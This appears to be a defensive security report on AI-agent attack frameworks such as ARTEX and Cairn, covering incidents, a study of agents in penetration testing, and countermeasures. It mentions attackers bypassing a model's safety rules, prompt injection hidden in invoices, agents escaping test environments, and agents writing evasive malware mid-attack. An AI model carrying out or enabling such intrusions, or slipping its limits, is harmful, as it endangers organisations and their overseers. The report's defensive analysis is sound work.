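The FBI's flash lists how ARTEX attackers broke into systems. Many of the methods exploit ordinary security mistakes, such as weak administrator passwords, passwords left in website code that any visitor can read, and web services that don't check who is making a request. The list also includes SQL injection, a technique researchers publicly described in 1998, in which an attacker gets a website to pass unauthorised commands to its database.

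Some of what the attackers did after breaking in takes more skill. The FBI recorded them forging the digital tokens that show a user has already logged in, and checking which Windows machines lacked a particular security product. These techniques are not new either. Russia's foreign intelligence service forged such tokens in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which became public in December 2020.

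The FBI matched this activity to numbered entries in MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, which supports CISA's claim. This test is easy to pass, though, because many of the entries are broad. One covers almost any attack that exploits a flaw in an internet-facing system, so an inventive attack of that kind would get the same number as a routine one.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes much the same thing in campaigns tracked by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. The attackers' agents automated intrusions "using standard tools" but left distinctive traces, so a familiar technique may look different in a company's logs when an agent uses it. CISA recommends the British cyber agency's alert, which is titled "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster".

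Google's language is more dramatic. In October the company wrote of "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions", and it subtitled its 16 November threat report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". A shorter post from the same day is titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) and also promotes Google's AI security product. These phrases describe how fast agents work and how much attackers delegate to them, so they neither contradict nor support CISA's claim about techniques.

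Old techniques can still be new to a particular victim. CISA says that agents pursue a greater variety of attack paths. A small manufacturer that has only dealt with password guessing and fraudulent emails may now have to deal with forged login tokens. It will not help the staff much that the technique is old if they have never had to look for it.

### Malicious code written during an attack

Italy's report fits CISA's claim less easily. On 23 November, the incident response team of Italy's national cybersecurity agency published a bulletin describing campaigns in which agents compromised large numbers of systems within a few hours, according to *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* (Faisal, 2026).

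According to Otto, the system behind one of these campaigns consisted of six agents. One assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found vulnerabilities, broke in and maintained access. The attackers had also bypassed the safety rules of the AI model they used. Once the agents controlled one machine, they used it to reach others that were not directly connected to the internet. In some cases they wrote malicious code during the attack to get past security tools.

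Most of these methods are conventional. Faisal writes that the agents looked for weak passwords and known flaws, and human intruders also use one machine to reach the next. Only the code written during the attack might count as a new technique.

Traditional antivirus software recognises a malicious file by comparing it with files that analysts have already seen. In about 1990, virus writers began to evade this check with programs that altered their own code with each copy. Those programs followed a fixed procedure, whereas an agent can write a different program for each machine and try again if security software blocks the first attempt. A skilled person can do that too, but it might take hours or days.

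This looks like a faster version of an old practice, but the speed matters a great deal. A list of known malicious files is of little use if every victim receives a different one. Software that watches what a program does should hold up better, because even a newly written program has to do something recognisable, such as collect passwords or send data out of the network. The Italian case therefore does not refute CISA's claim about techniques, but it shows that some established defences will weaken more than others.

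### A flaw that nobody had reported

The best evidence against the half of CISA's claim that concerns vulnerabilities comes from the Cairn server that Amazon's researchers found on 10 September. The server held the full history of the operator's instructions and the agents' output, so Amazon could see what the agents had decided for themselves. Investigators usually have to infer this from a victim's logs.

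*Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 8 September and ran for about 48 hours. Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the instructions, the server's time zone and the choice of targets. Most of the campaign failed. At one university, the agents tried and failed to exploit Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that has been public since 2021.

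The agents did better against a server running MONAI Label, a free AI-assisted tool for labelling medical images. They examined the program, found a flaw that let them write files where they should not have been able to, and used it to take full control of the server. They wrote their first file about 11 minutes after first surveying the program. The attacker then used the same flaw to break into a second university.

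A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's developers have a fix. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that Amazon has "high confidence" that this flaw was one. Amazon's researchers found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it in vulnerability databases. Someone may have known about it privately, but the server's records suggest that these agents discovered it themselves. The developers of MONAI Label have since fixed the flaw.

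On 23 November, CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to install the update. A week later it wrote that the frameworks do not change the vulnerabilities attackers target. That statement is hard to reconcile with the catalogue entry if "vulnerabilities" means individual flaws. It is easier to defend if CISA meant kinds of vulnerability, because the MONAI Label flaw was a path traversal, a type of mistake that programmers and testers have known about for decades.

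A competent human tester who looked closely could probably have found the flaw too. If attackers point cheap agents at many such specialised tools, they will exploit more flaws before anyone reports them, even if every flaw is of a familiar type. One case is not enough to show that this has begun on a large scale.

The distinction between flaws and types of flaw matters to defenders because an organisation can't install an update that doesn't exist yet. Other measures on CISA's list don't depend on knowing about the flaw. Outsiders can't directly attack a server that can't be reached from the internet, and they gain less from taking over one that has access to little else. The exception therefore weakens CISA's claim more than its advice, but an organisation that relied mainly on installing updates promptly would have been exposed.

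Cairn may be more likely than ARTEX to produce surprises of this kind. Eyal Sela, a researcher at Gambit Security, told Greig that Cairn has no internal structure designed for cybersecurity, which makes it less predictable. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but nobody has tested it in a published comparison of the two tools.

Google's account of the Cairn intrusions at US aerospace companies adds little evidence on whether the tools change methods or only speed. According to Greig, Google wrote that Cairn was good at getting from a target's network address to the attacker's final objective, which shows how much of an attack it can handle. Greig does not report any unknown flaw or new technique in those intrusions.

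### Agents and professionals on the same network

These cases are all attacks that somebody happened to discover, and none includes a comparison with people doing the same work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) provides one. In the study, ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines.

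Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers tested six existing agents and their own new framework, ARTEMIS, which is unrelated to ARTEX. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that creates as many specialised agents as it needs, and a separate component that checks findings before submitting them. The researchers ran one version that used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout and another that used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

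Each vulnerability added a complexity score and a severity weight to a tester's total. The weight ranged from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. If *D* is the difficulty of detecting a flaw and *E* the difficulty of exploiting it, the complexity score was *D* + *E* for a tester who exploited the flaw, and *D* − 0.2*E* for one who only confirmed that it was there. The formula gives more points for difficult work, but an attacker needs only one easy way in, so the scores are a better guide to skill than to danger.

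| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Only one person beat it on severity, but on complexity the best professional scored 67.4 and ARTEMIS 41.2. Both versions of ARTEMIS reported some flaws that weren't real, while eight of the ten professionals reported none. The agents also struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen. Of the existing agents missing from the table, two refused the task and one stalled early.

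GPT-5 appears three times in the table, with scores of 53.2, 38.6 and 19.4. The framework around the model probably accounts for much of the difference, although with so few runs some of it could be luck. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, but ARTEMIS kept going. ARTEMIS had almost no advantage on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking exercises, where it solved 48.6 per cent with GPT-5, compared with 45.9 per cent for CyAgent.

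Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS improves how a model plans and carries out work on a large network but does not add to its knowledge of cybersecurity. Their study is probably the closest thing to a controlled test of CISA's claim. A framework of this kind helps a model organise its work and persist with it, using techniques the model already knows.

The researchers say some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The version that placed second may not have cost $18 an hour.

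The study was limited to one network, ten people, and a single trial of each version of ARTEMIS. Everyone started with a student's account, which a real attacker would first have to steal. The university's IT staff knew about the test and watched for problems, but weren't trying to throw the testers out.

The ranking is also out of date, because developers have released much stronger models since. *The Offensive Frontier*, by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, describes a later result in which a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen calls this the step from AI-assisted hacking to autonomous operations. It also argues that testing a model alone understates the risk because its tools and framework matter so much, which agrees with the earlier study. Booz Allen uses the result to argue for a faster build-up of American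 cyber defences, from which it could profit, but in the Cairn case real attackers' agents worked with similar independence.

### Attackers

CISA's claim does not cover who the attackers are. Besides warning about people with minimal expertise, the FBI wrote in its flash that small groups can now run several intrusion campaigns at once, "at a scale previously unavailable to them". Such a group may already be very skilled and lack only staff.

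The evidence for the statement about small groups is better. The operator in Amazon's case started attacks on several universities with a list of addresses and one short instruction. Townsend (2026) reported in September, in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, that Google had observed a similar change. "Lesser-resourced" is often more accurate than "unskilled" here, because agents replace many hours of work whether or not the operator could have done it.

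Italy's agency agrees with the FBI about attackers' skill. According to Otto, it said that less experienced attackers could now achieve power and reach that they rarely had with traditional hacking. The university study makes this plausible, because software as good as ARTEMIS would give an attacker nearly a strong professional's ability to find flaws. But the people running ARTEMIS had also built it, so the study did not test what a beginner could do with it.

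Beginners seem to find the frameworks harder to run than the official warnings imply. Ian Gray of Flashpoint told Otto that criminals are "still figuring out" how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors and offer to work for free to learn. Gray is watching for services that would run a framework for paying customers. Something similar happened with ransomware when skilled groups began renting out their software to criminals who could not have written it.

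The tools have probably changed the barriers to attack more than they have removed them. An attacker no longer needs to know how to exploit a particular flaw, but still has to set up the software, pay for a model or steal access to one, and recognise when the agents have falsely reported success. Those skills are easier to learn than hacking, and a hosted service would remove the need for most of them.

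### Victims

Attackers who use the frameworks may be breaking into different systems as well as reaching more organisations. The FBI wrote that ARTEX is especially good at exploiting systems that get less security attention than an organisation's main applications. The FBI's examples include websites for suppliers and partners, applications for employees, old services that are still running, and software that individual business units set up themselves.

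The universities in Amazon's case fit this pattern, since the agents failed against the better-known targets and succeeded against a specialised imaging tool. The aerospace companies fit it less well, because foreign intelligence services have been trying to break into that industry for decades. For companies like these, a framework is more likely to mean extra attempts by attackers they already face.

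No agency has published victim figures from before and after the frameworks appeared, so it is hard to say how many organisations have become targets because of them. Cost is some reason to expect the number to grow. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, said that if autonomous attacks are available "at bargain prices", the country may have to prepare for an avalanche of them.

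Being small or obscure protects an organisation less when attacks are cheap to run. Many organisations have put off replacing old systems because nobody seemed interested in attacking them, and each delay adds to their technical debt. In a statement quoted in Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026), Andrea Quacivi, the director of Italy's cybersecurity agency, warned chief executives and senior public officials that this debt could now be fatal and told them to clear it without delay.

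## Reducing what attackers can reach

Clearing technical debt, as the head of Italy's agency demanded, leaves attackers less to work with. In its alert, CISA sets out a broader plan of this kind, telling organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, install security updates in order of risk, adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods, give every account as little access as it needs, and divide their networks into separate parts. Companies need the same protections as before but need them more urgently, according to Geller's (2026) summary of the agency's position in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*.

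### Fewer systems on the internet

If a company takes an old booking system off the internet, or lets staff reach it only through a private connection, outside agents can't examine it during reconnaissance or use it for initial access. This works even against unreported flaws, such as the one Cairn's agents found in MONAI Label.

For systems that have to stay online, CISA recommends compensating controls, which lower the risk without removing the exposure. For example, an organisation might accept connections only from known addresses or put a separate login page in front of an application.

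Organisations are most likely to leave a system exposed when they have forgotten it exists, so in its December announcement the FBI tells them to list everything they have on the internet, including supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, sales-support tools, old services and connections to other companies' software. These are largely the same neglected systems that ARTEX exploits well, according to the November flash. The FBI also wants organisations to restrict the control panels of cloud services, network devices and backup platforms to trusted networks or dedicated connections. The public has no reason to see a backup platform's login page, and an intruder who gets past it may gain control of a great deal.

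Such a list goes out of date when someone sets up a new server. It also covers only what the organisation runs itself. Even if ConnectWise's customers had taken all their own servers offline, the attackers could still have signed in to the customers' tenants through the supplier's approved applications.

### Directive 26-04 and its deadlines

Installing security updates, or patching, mainly prevents initial access by fixing known flaws, although intruders also use unpatched flaws inside a network to gain privileges or move between machines. Few organisations can install every update at once, because updates need testing and some interrupt a service. CISA advises patching the most dangerous flaws first, and refers readers to Binding Operational Directive 26-04 for a way to choose them.

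CISA (2026) issued the directive on 10 June, about a month before ARTEX appeared, and warned that AI might shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Federal civilian agencies must comply, but CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) exempts national security systems and certain systems that the military and intelligence agencies run. Contractors must comply only if their contracts require it, but agencies must review those contracts, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA would like everyone else to follow the method voluntarily. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," said Butera, a CISA official, in remarks reported by AFCEA, an association for military and government technology professionals.

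To find the deadline for a flaw, an agency answers four questions:

- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit?
- Can strangers reach the affected system from a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding the target to exploiting the flaw?
- Does the flaw give an attacker total control of the affected software, or only partial control?

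There are sixteen possible combinations of answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each.

| Type of flaw | In catalogue, exposed | In catalogue, not exposed | Not in catalogue, exposed | Not in catalogue, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days + check | 3 days + check | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
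| Not automatable, total control | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Check" means forensic triage, a search for signs that somebody has already broken in. The search is necessary because a patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy describes it, calls for agencies to save evidence such as the contents of a machine's memory before they patch, and to write a report within 72 hours of the flaw being added to the catalogue.

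Automox, a company that sells patching software, stresses that the deadline depends on which risk factors a flaw combines, not how many it has. The number is still usually a good guide, since any three of the four factors mean a three-day deadline. The exceptions are mostly less urgent flaws. A flaw that attackers are known to exploit gets at most 14 days even if it has no other risk factor, while one whose only risk factor is that it gives attackers total control can wait for the next upgrade.

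Agencies also get more time to fix many flaws if they take the affected systems off the public internet. An automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the catalogue has a deadline of three days on an exposed system and 60 days on one that isn't exposed. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that removing a system from public exposure can move 76.7 per cent of its vulnerabilities to a longer deadline. The deadline stays the same for the most dangerous flaws in the catalogue, presumably because an intruder who is already inside could use them. According to Automox, CISA treats a system as exposed unless the agency can prove otherwise.

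### Where patching falls short

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, but CISA was already setting very short ones in October. On Tuesday 27 October, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had two days left to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Attackers could use the flaws to take over government web servers without a password.

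*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and raises the concern that people will take them for a schedule every organisation should follow. It also points out that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet added to its catalogue. The MONAI Label flaw had no patch and was not yet in the catalogue when Cairn's agents used it.

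The ranking also depends on information that agencies may not have. According to its directive, CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every flaw catalogued in CVE, the public numbering system, and leaves each agency to determine only exposure. In June, Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's ratings covered only 45.8 per cent of these flaws. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells its own ratings, so it gains from pointing out the gap. Many of the unrated flaws may be old, because CISA's rating programme began only a few years ago. But old flaws are common on neglected systems, where agents seem to do well.

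A flaw that CISA rated as hard to automate in 2024 might deserve a different rating now. An agent that can read an error message and try again may be able to complete steps that a fixed script could not.

Most organisations were already falling behind on fixing vulnerabilities before the new deadlines. Tenable cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that the share of vulnerabilities organisations had fully fixed fell in 2025 from 38 per cent the year before. Even an agency that meets a three-day deadline gives attackers up to three days to try to exploit the flaw, which is a long time for software that can run continuously.

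### Sign-ins that resist phishing

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It mostly protects against attackers breaking in with a guessed or stolen password, but it can also stop an intruder from using a password found after getting in. Many organisations send a code to the user's phone as the second proof. A criminal can get around this with a fake login page that asks for the password and the code, then enters them on the real site.

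Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, tie the login to the real site's address. The user's device won't produce a valid response for a fake page, so the user has no working credential to give the attacker.

CISA also tells organisations to eliminate "legacy authentication", meaning older ways of signing in that often accept a password alone. If one of these remains switched on, an attacker can use it to bypass the stronger login. According to the FBI's December announcement, attackers' servers held scripts for testing credentials against several kinds of login system, including those for email. An agent that tries each system in turn will probably find any older login method the organisation forgot to switch off.

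Even perfectly secured employee logins do not protect the identities that software uses, such as those of the ConnectWise applications, which Storm-0940 used. Attackers can also take over an account by resetting its password, or forge a login token. The FBI recorded both techniques in connection with ARTEX.

### Least privilege for people and machines

Under the principle of least privilege, each account can do only what its job requires. A receptionist's account can't change the payroll, so an intruder who steals that account can't either. This makes it harder for intruders to gain privileged access and move around the network. CISA adds that public-facing appliances, such as remote-access gateways, should be able to reach only the internal resources they need. It says the same of service principals, the identities that applications use in a cloud tenant.

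Permissions tend to accumulate because employees who change roles keep their old access, and people installing software give it administrator rights to stop error messages. Removing these permissions later is risky for whoever does it, since something may stop working and nobody may know why. Some programs, such as backup software, also need broad access. Least privilege could have limited what Storm-0940 did with ConnectWise's applications, but the applications would still have needed some access.

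The FBI concentrates on the accounts that software uses. It wants organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that have "tight, task-specific permissions". A stolen permanent key works until somebody changes it, and many organisations never change theirs. One entry in the FBI's flash describes an attacker who forged an administrator's token with authentication keys that the victim had not changed.

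Exposed credentials are a serious problem because agents are good at looking for them. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. OAuth is a standard that lets one program act in another service without knowing a user's password, and the secret is in effect the program's own password. Developers sometimes leave these secrets in code they publish. An attacker who finds one can sign in as the application and do whatever it has permission to do. In the attacks Microsoft describes, the agents went on to act inside the victims' organisations.

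The owner has to cancel the secret so that every copy stops working. Deleting it from the code is not enough, because code-sharing sites keep earlier versions, which an agent can read as easily as the current one. The FBI also reports that agents tampered with a system for distributing iPhone apps after finding exposed cloud credentials, so a leaked secret can endanger an organisation's customers as well.

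A token that lasts an hour will usually have expired by the time a stranger finds it in published code. A short lifetime offers less protection against an agent already on the machine that uses the token, because the agent can try it within seconds, so narrow permissions matter more in that case. An intruder who controls the system that issues short-lived tokens can also get new ones. Older software may accept only a fixed password, so its owner can do little except restrict what the account can do and change the password regularly.

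Least privilege applies to office AI assistants too. An attacker can hide instructions in an invoice or email that the assistant reads. The FBI says that any internal tool that reads such material should be unable to make payments, alter records or change settings without a person's approval. This limit is safer than relying on the assistant to detect malicious instructions.

### Dividing the network

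Segmentation puts physical or logical boundaries inside a network. A hospital might separate its visitors' wifi, office computers and medical devices, and allow only a few necessary connections between them. Segmentation does little to prevent the first break-in, but it can prevent lateral movement and may make exfiltration harder.

Network segmentation fails at the connections it has to allow. Office staff need to reach the records system, so an intruder with a staff computer may be able to reach it too. Administrators also open connections for projects and forget to close them. In the Italian campaign, agents used a captured machine to reach others with no direct internet connection. Segmenting an organisation's own network also has no effect on trust between cloud tenants. In at least one of the FBI's cases, ARTEX users exploited that trust to get in through a partner.

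In a 2024 advisory on a test attack against a federal organisation, CISA recommended strong segmentation to slow lateral movement. CISA had found that the organisation lacked adequate controls to prevent and detect the attack, and that bureaucracy and scattered teams had hindered its defenders.

### Evidence that ordinary controls work

Endpoint protection, the security software on individual computers and servers, provides the best official example of a control stopping an agent. In the flash, the FBI lists four techniques that ARTEX users tried in order to move to domain controllers, the servers that run a Windows network's central directory, and says that endpoint protection blocked the attempts.

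Whoever controls a domain controller can usually control most of the network, so stopping the attackers there was important. The software did not need to be new to do this, because the four techniques are well known. But the FBI does not say how many victims the entry covers or whether the attackers found another way in. The same table records attackers looking for Windows machines that lacked a particular company's protection. They evidently expected the software to hinder them and some machines to lack it. Even if an organisation protects 95 per cent of its computers, an agent can look for the few that are unprotected.

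Password controls also worked in some cases. Storm-0940's password guesses before the ConnectWise attack all failed, as did those of Cairn's agents at a university. Both attackers eventually got in by another route. This is a good argument for several layers of defence, since one successful layer may achieve little against an attacker who can keep trying.

Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, found that most of the weaknesses in recent intrusions by AI agents were ordinary: accounts with too much access, needlessly exposed internal systems and everyday configuration mistakes. The title refers to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where investigators reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days. If most successful attacks depend on mistakes like these, fixing them should prevent many attacks. However, Lorica's examples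 are incidents that attracted attention and may not be typical.

### Fixing paths before severity lists

The FBI advises security teams against simply fixing flaws in order of severity score (usually 0 to 10), as they commonly do. It says attacks with AI "rapidly chain together multiple low-level misconfigurations to gain administrative control", so organisations should also remove even minor weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems.

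Consider an invented county government with three minor faults:

1. An old supplier portal, still on the internet, reveals the password of an account that can only store reports on an internal file server.
2. An administrator once saved a maintenance file on that server, and the file contains the password of the backup account.
3. The backup account has full administrator rights because this made the software easier to install.

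An agent that gets the reporting account's password can open the file server, find the backup password there and sign in as an administrator. None of these faults looks urgent on its own, because the reporting account can do very little, outsiders can't normally open the file server, and nobody outside the IT office should know the backup password.

The county could break this chain at any point. Closing the portal might be quickest, but if two other neglected websites also give access to the file server, that would remove only one of three paths. Taking administrator rights away from the backup account would block all three at the last step, so it is the best single fix for preventing administrator control. An intruder could still reach the file server, and the backup account could still copy a lot of data. The county should also change both passwords and close the portal, but it can do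 that afterwards.

Directive 26-04 would not have helped the county find this chain, because it ranks software flaws that have CVE numbers. A password in the wrong file and an account with excessive rights don't have CVE numbers, so a team could meet every deadline and still leave the whole path open.

*The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems* (Kohler, 2026) also argues that defenders should map these paths and cut them before attackers use them. Kohler's company, SpecterOps, sells software for this and advertises "choke points" where one fix removes thousands of paths. The backup account in the example is a small choke point. Real organisations may not have such convenient ones, depending on their networks, and SpecterOps has an interest in saying that they do. Still, defenders have an advantage in finding paths because they can read their own directory and permission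 settings, whereas an intruder has to discover them piece by piece.

A map of attack paths can be wrong, especially if it leaves out a forgotten system or a recent change. Severity scores are still useful because a critical flaw on a machine that seems to give attackers no route to other systems may matter a great deal if the map has missed a connection.

### Testing with automated tools

The FBI notes that traditional penetration tests are periodic and measure how well an organisation resists attackers who work at human speed. A yearly test in January would miss a portal put online in March. The FBI suggests automated testing to find routes to higher privileges before attackers do.

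The university experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some reason to think this would work, since their better agent system outscored nine of ten professionals. At the $18 an hour they reported for some versions, ten hours of testing a week would cost about $9,400 a year. The organisation would also need someone to check the results for false findings. Testing improves security only if someone fixes the flaws it finds, so it may not help a team that is already behind on fixes.

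Agents used for security testing also need limits. ARTEX was quick to consider other companies' systems when Baldur Security tested it, and Lorica mentions agents that escaped test environments. Venture in Security's *How AI is actually remaking security* says defenders may spend months deciding where agents can operate and what they can access, while attackers have no such concerns. A small organisation could start with a test that only reads settings and reports risky paths, and save any attempts to exploit those paths for a supervised session.

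### Defensive minimalism

Florian Roth argues for reducing exposure further. Zorz reports that Roth calls for "defensive minimalism", in which organisations cut what attackers can reach to the smallest set of capabilities that people need for their jobs.

Roth's reason is that obscurity no longer protects anyone, because agents can search everywhere, including the history of published code and archived copies of an organisation's website. Roth thinks better detection can't fully make up for this, because people take longer to decide what to do than software takes to raise an alarm. "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour," Roth writes. An intruder may need only minutes, so it is safest to keep the intruder from finding the system at all.

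Venture in Security also considers obscurity useless as a defence, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* proposes reduction and isolation to shrink the problem defenders face. Running fewer systems also saves work, because an organisation doesn't have to patch, monitor or maintain a login page for a system it has switched off.

It is hard to find out which systems people need. A department may use an old program only once a year, to prepare its accounts, and discover in April that someone removed it in November. If the security team is too strict, staff may set up replacements without telling anyone, adding new systems that the organisation has no record of.

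Old equipment is a harder obstacle. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes an airport computer that the airport can't simply update or remove. It still runs Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, because other software on it depends on something from before 2007. Ellis adds that change boards, annual budgets and supplier reviews slow defenders down while an attacker's agents keep working. CISA's 2024 advisory supports this point, since bureaucracy hindered the federal organisation in its test attack, which had far more resources than a typical town.

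This objection is about how quickly organisations can follow Roth's advice, and doesn't show the advice is wrong. If the airport can't replace the computer, it can at least cut the connections the computer doesn't need. But even that takes someone who understands the old system, and a school district with two IT staff may not have one. The district can hire a managed service provider, but it will then depend on the provider's security as well as its own.

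## Detecting automated intrusions

Attackers can still target any system an organisation has to keep online, so CISA also gives advice on detecting intrusions. It recommends copying logs to a separate, protected system, watching for bursts of activity and disabled security tools, and examining unusual outgoing connections. Security teams have used these measures against human intruders for years. They are also well suited to detecting agents, which do so much in a short time and leave a record of most of it.

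### Logs on a separate system

A log is a computer's record of events such as logins, opened files and refused connections. Many computers store their own logs, so an intruder with administrator rights can delete or alter them. CISA tells organisations to send copies to a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects logs from many systems, lets staff search them together and raises alerts. Defenders should monitor the platform and protect it from tampering. At the least, an administrator's password for the ordinary network should not also work on the SIEM.

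When an intruder works fast, how soon copies of the logs leave the machine matters. If a server sends its logs once an hour, an agent that takes control just after a transfer has most of an hour to erase the evidence of how it got in. If the server sends each event within seconds, the agent can still block later events, but it can't take back those already sent.

Collecting logs in one place also helps detect agents that work on several systems at once. In a single minute, a county's website might record six odd requests, its email server four failed logins, and its file server a login from an unfamiliar machine. Each system's administrator would probably ignore the activity on that system alone, but someone who saw all three records together would be more likely to suspect an intruder.

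A SIEM can search only the logs it receives. In the ConnectWise campaign, Storm-0940 signed in through applications that customers had already approved, without using any employee's login. Microsoft 365 records application sign-ins separately, so a team that collected only employee sign-in logs would have missed the attack. Antipov reports that Microsoft advised customers to check the sign-in logs of service applications, permission changes, and requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change Microsoft 365 data.

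### Bursts of activity

A burst alert fires when a count, such as failed logins per minute, exceeds a limit. A person typing passwords by hand might manage ten a minute, while software can send thousands. The alert detects any kind of automation, so it cannot show whether an AI agent was involved, but defenders do not need to know that right away to stop the attack.

Storm-0940's password guessing before the ConnectWise attack shows how conspicuous automation can be. Rojas (2026), in *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants*, reports that the guessing peaked on 11 October, with more than 111,000 failures in one day, and that 48 accounts had more than 1,000 failures each. Nearly 98 per cent of the activity was lockouts, which are temporary blocks on accounts after too many wrong passwords. If this means that those attempts reached accounts that were already locked, only about 3,000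 of the campaign's 151,000 attempts tested a password.

In password spraying, attackers normally try a few common passwords on many accounts to avoid lockouts. Storm-0940 made so many attempts so quickly that it lost this advantage. This made the attack easier to detect and probably did little to improve its chances.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives advice similar to CISA's. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells defenders to watch for rapid retries and unusual volumes of requests, and to set rate limits on accounts, access tokens and logged-in sessions. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given time, slows an agent down and helps defenders detect it because ordinary users rarely reach the cap.

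The limits are hard to set well. If they are too low, a nightly backup or a run of forgotten passwords on a Monday morning will trigger alerts, and staff will learn to ignore them. Only the most careless attackers will exceed limits that are too high. Giving each system its own limit helps, since 500 requests a minute may be normal for a public website but alarming for a payroll system.

### Disabled security tools

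CISA lists disabled security tools as a sign of an attack with an agentic offensive framework. Security software on individual machines stopped some ARTEX users from reaching the servers that control a Windows network, so an intruder with enough rights has good reason to switch it off. Human intruders also disable these tools, but a fast intrusion leaves defenders less time to notice.

Software that has stopped running can't report that it has stopped, so the alert has to come from another machine. Usually each computer sends regular messages to a central server, which raises an alert if they stop. An attacking agent may generate a lot of detectable activity on the rest of the network while one important machine sends nothing.

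When a machine's security software stops reporting, the cause is often harmless, such as a closed laptop or an update that needs a restart. It is more suspicious when the software on a server stops reporting but the server stays on the network. Some IT teams wait a day before investigating, which is too long if an intruder can gain privileged access in three hours.

This check does not cover computers that never had the security software, and the FBI has seen ARTEX users look for such computers. Defenders can find them first by comparing the computers on their network with those listed in the software's control panel.

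### Unusual outgoing connections

CISA advises organisations to examine outgoing traffic that differs from a system's normal activity, because the frameworks may connect to outside services while they exploit a flaw or copy data out. A public web server, for example, mostly answers requests from visitors and contacts a few familiar addresses for updates. If it begins sending large files to an address it has never contacted before, the organisation should investigate.

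The check works best on machines that do a few routine tasks. An employee's laptop contacts hundreds of websites in a day, so a new one means little. On a server, the check can reveal an intruder who got in through an unreported flaw, as Cairn's agents did at a university, because it doesn't depend on recognising the flaw.

The framework usually runs on the attacker's own server and contacts the language model from there, so defenders should expect to see only the resulting scans, logins and commands, not traffic to an AI company. Even if an agent did contact a model from inside the victim's network, the traffic might look like an employee using an AI assistant.

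Data stolen from the cloud may never pass through the victim's own network either. Burke quotes Microsoft as saying that Storm-0940 has stolen email and other data through Microsoft Graph. The data goes from Microsoft's servers to the attacker, so a device monitoring the office internet connection would not detect the transfer. The customer would have to look for the theft in its cloud logs.

### Speed at the expense of stealth

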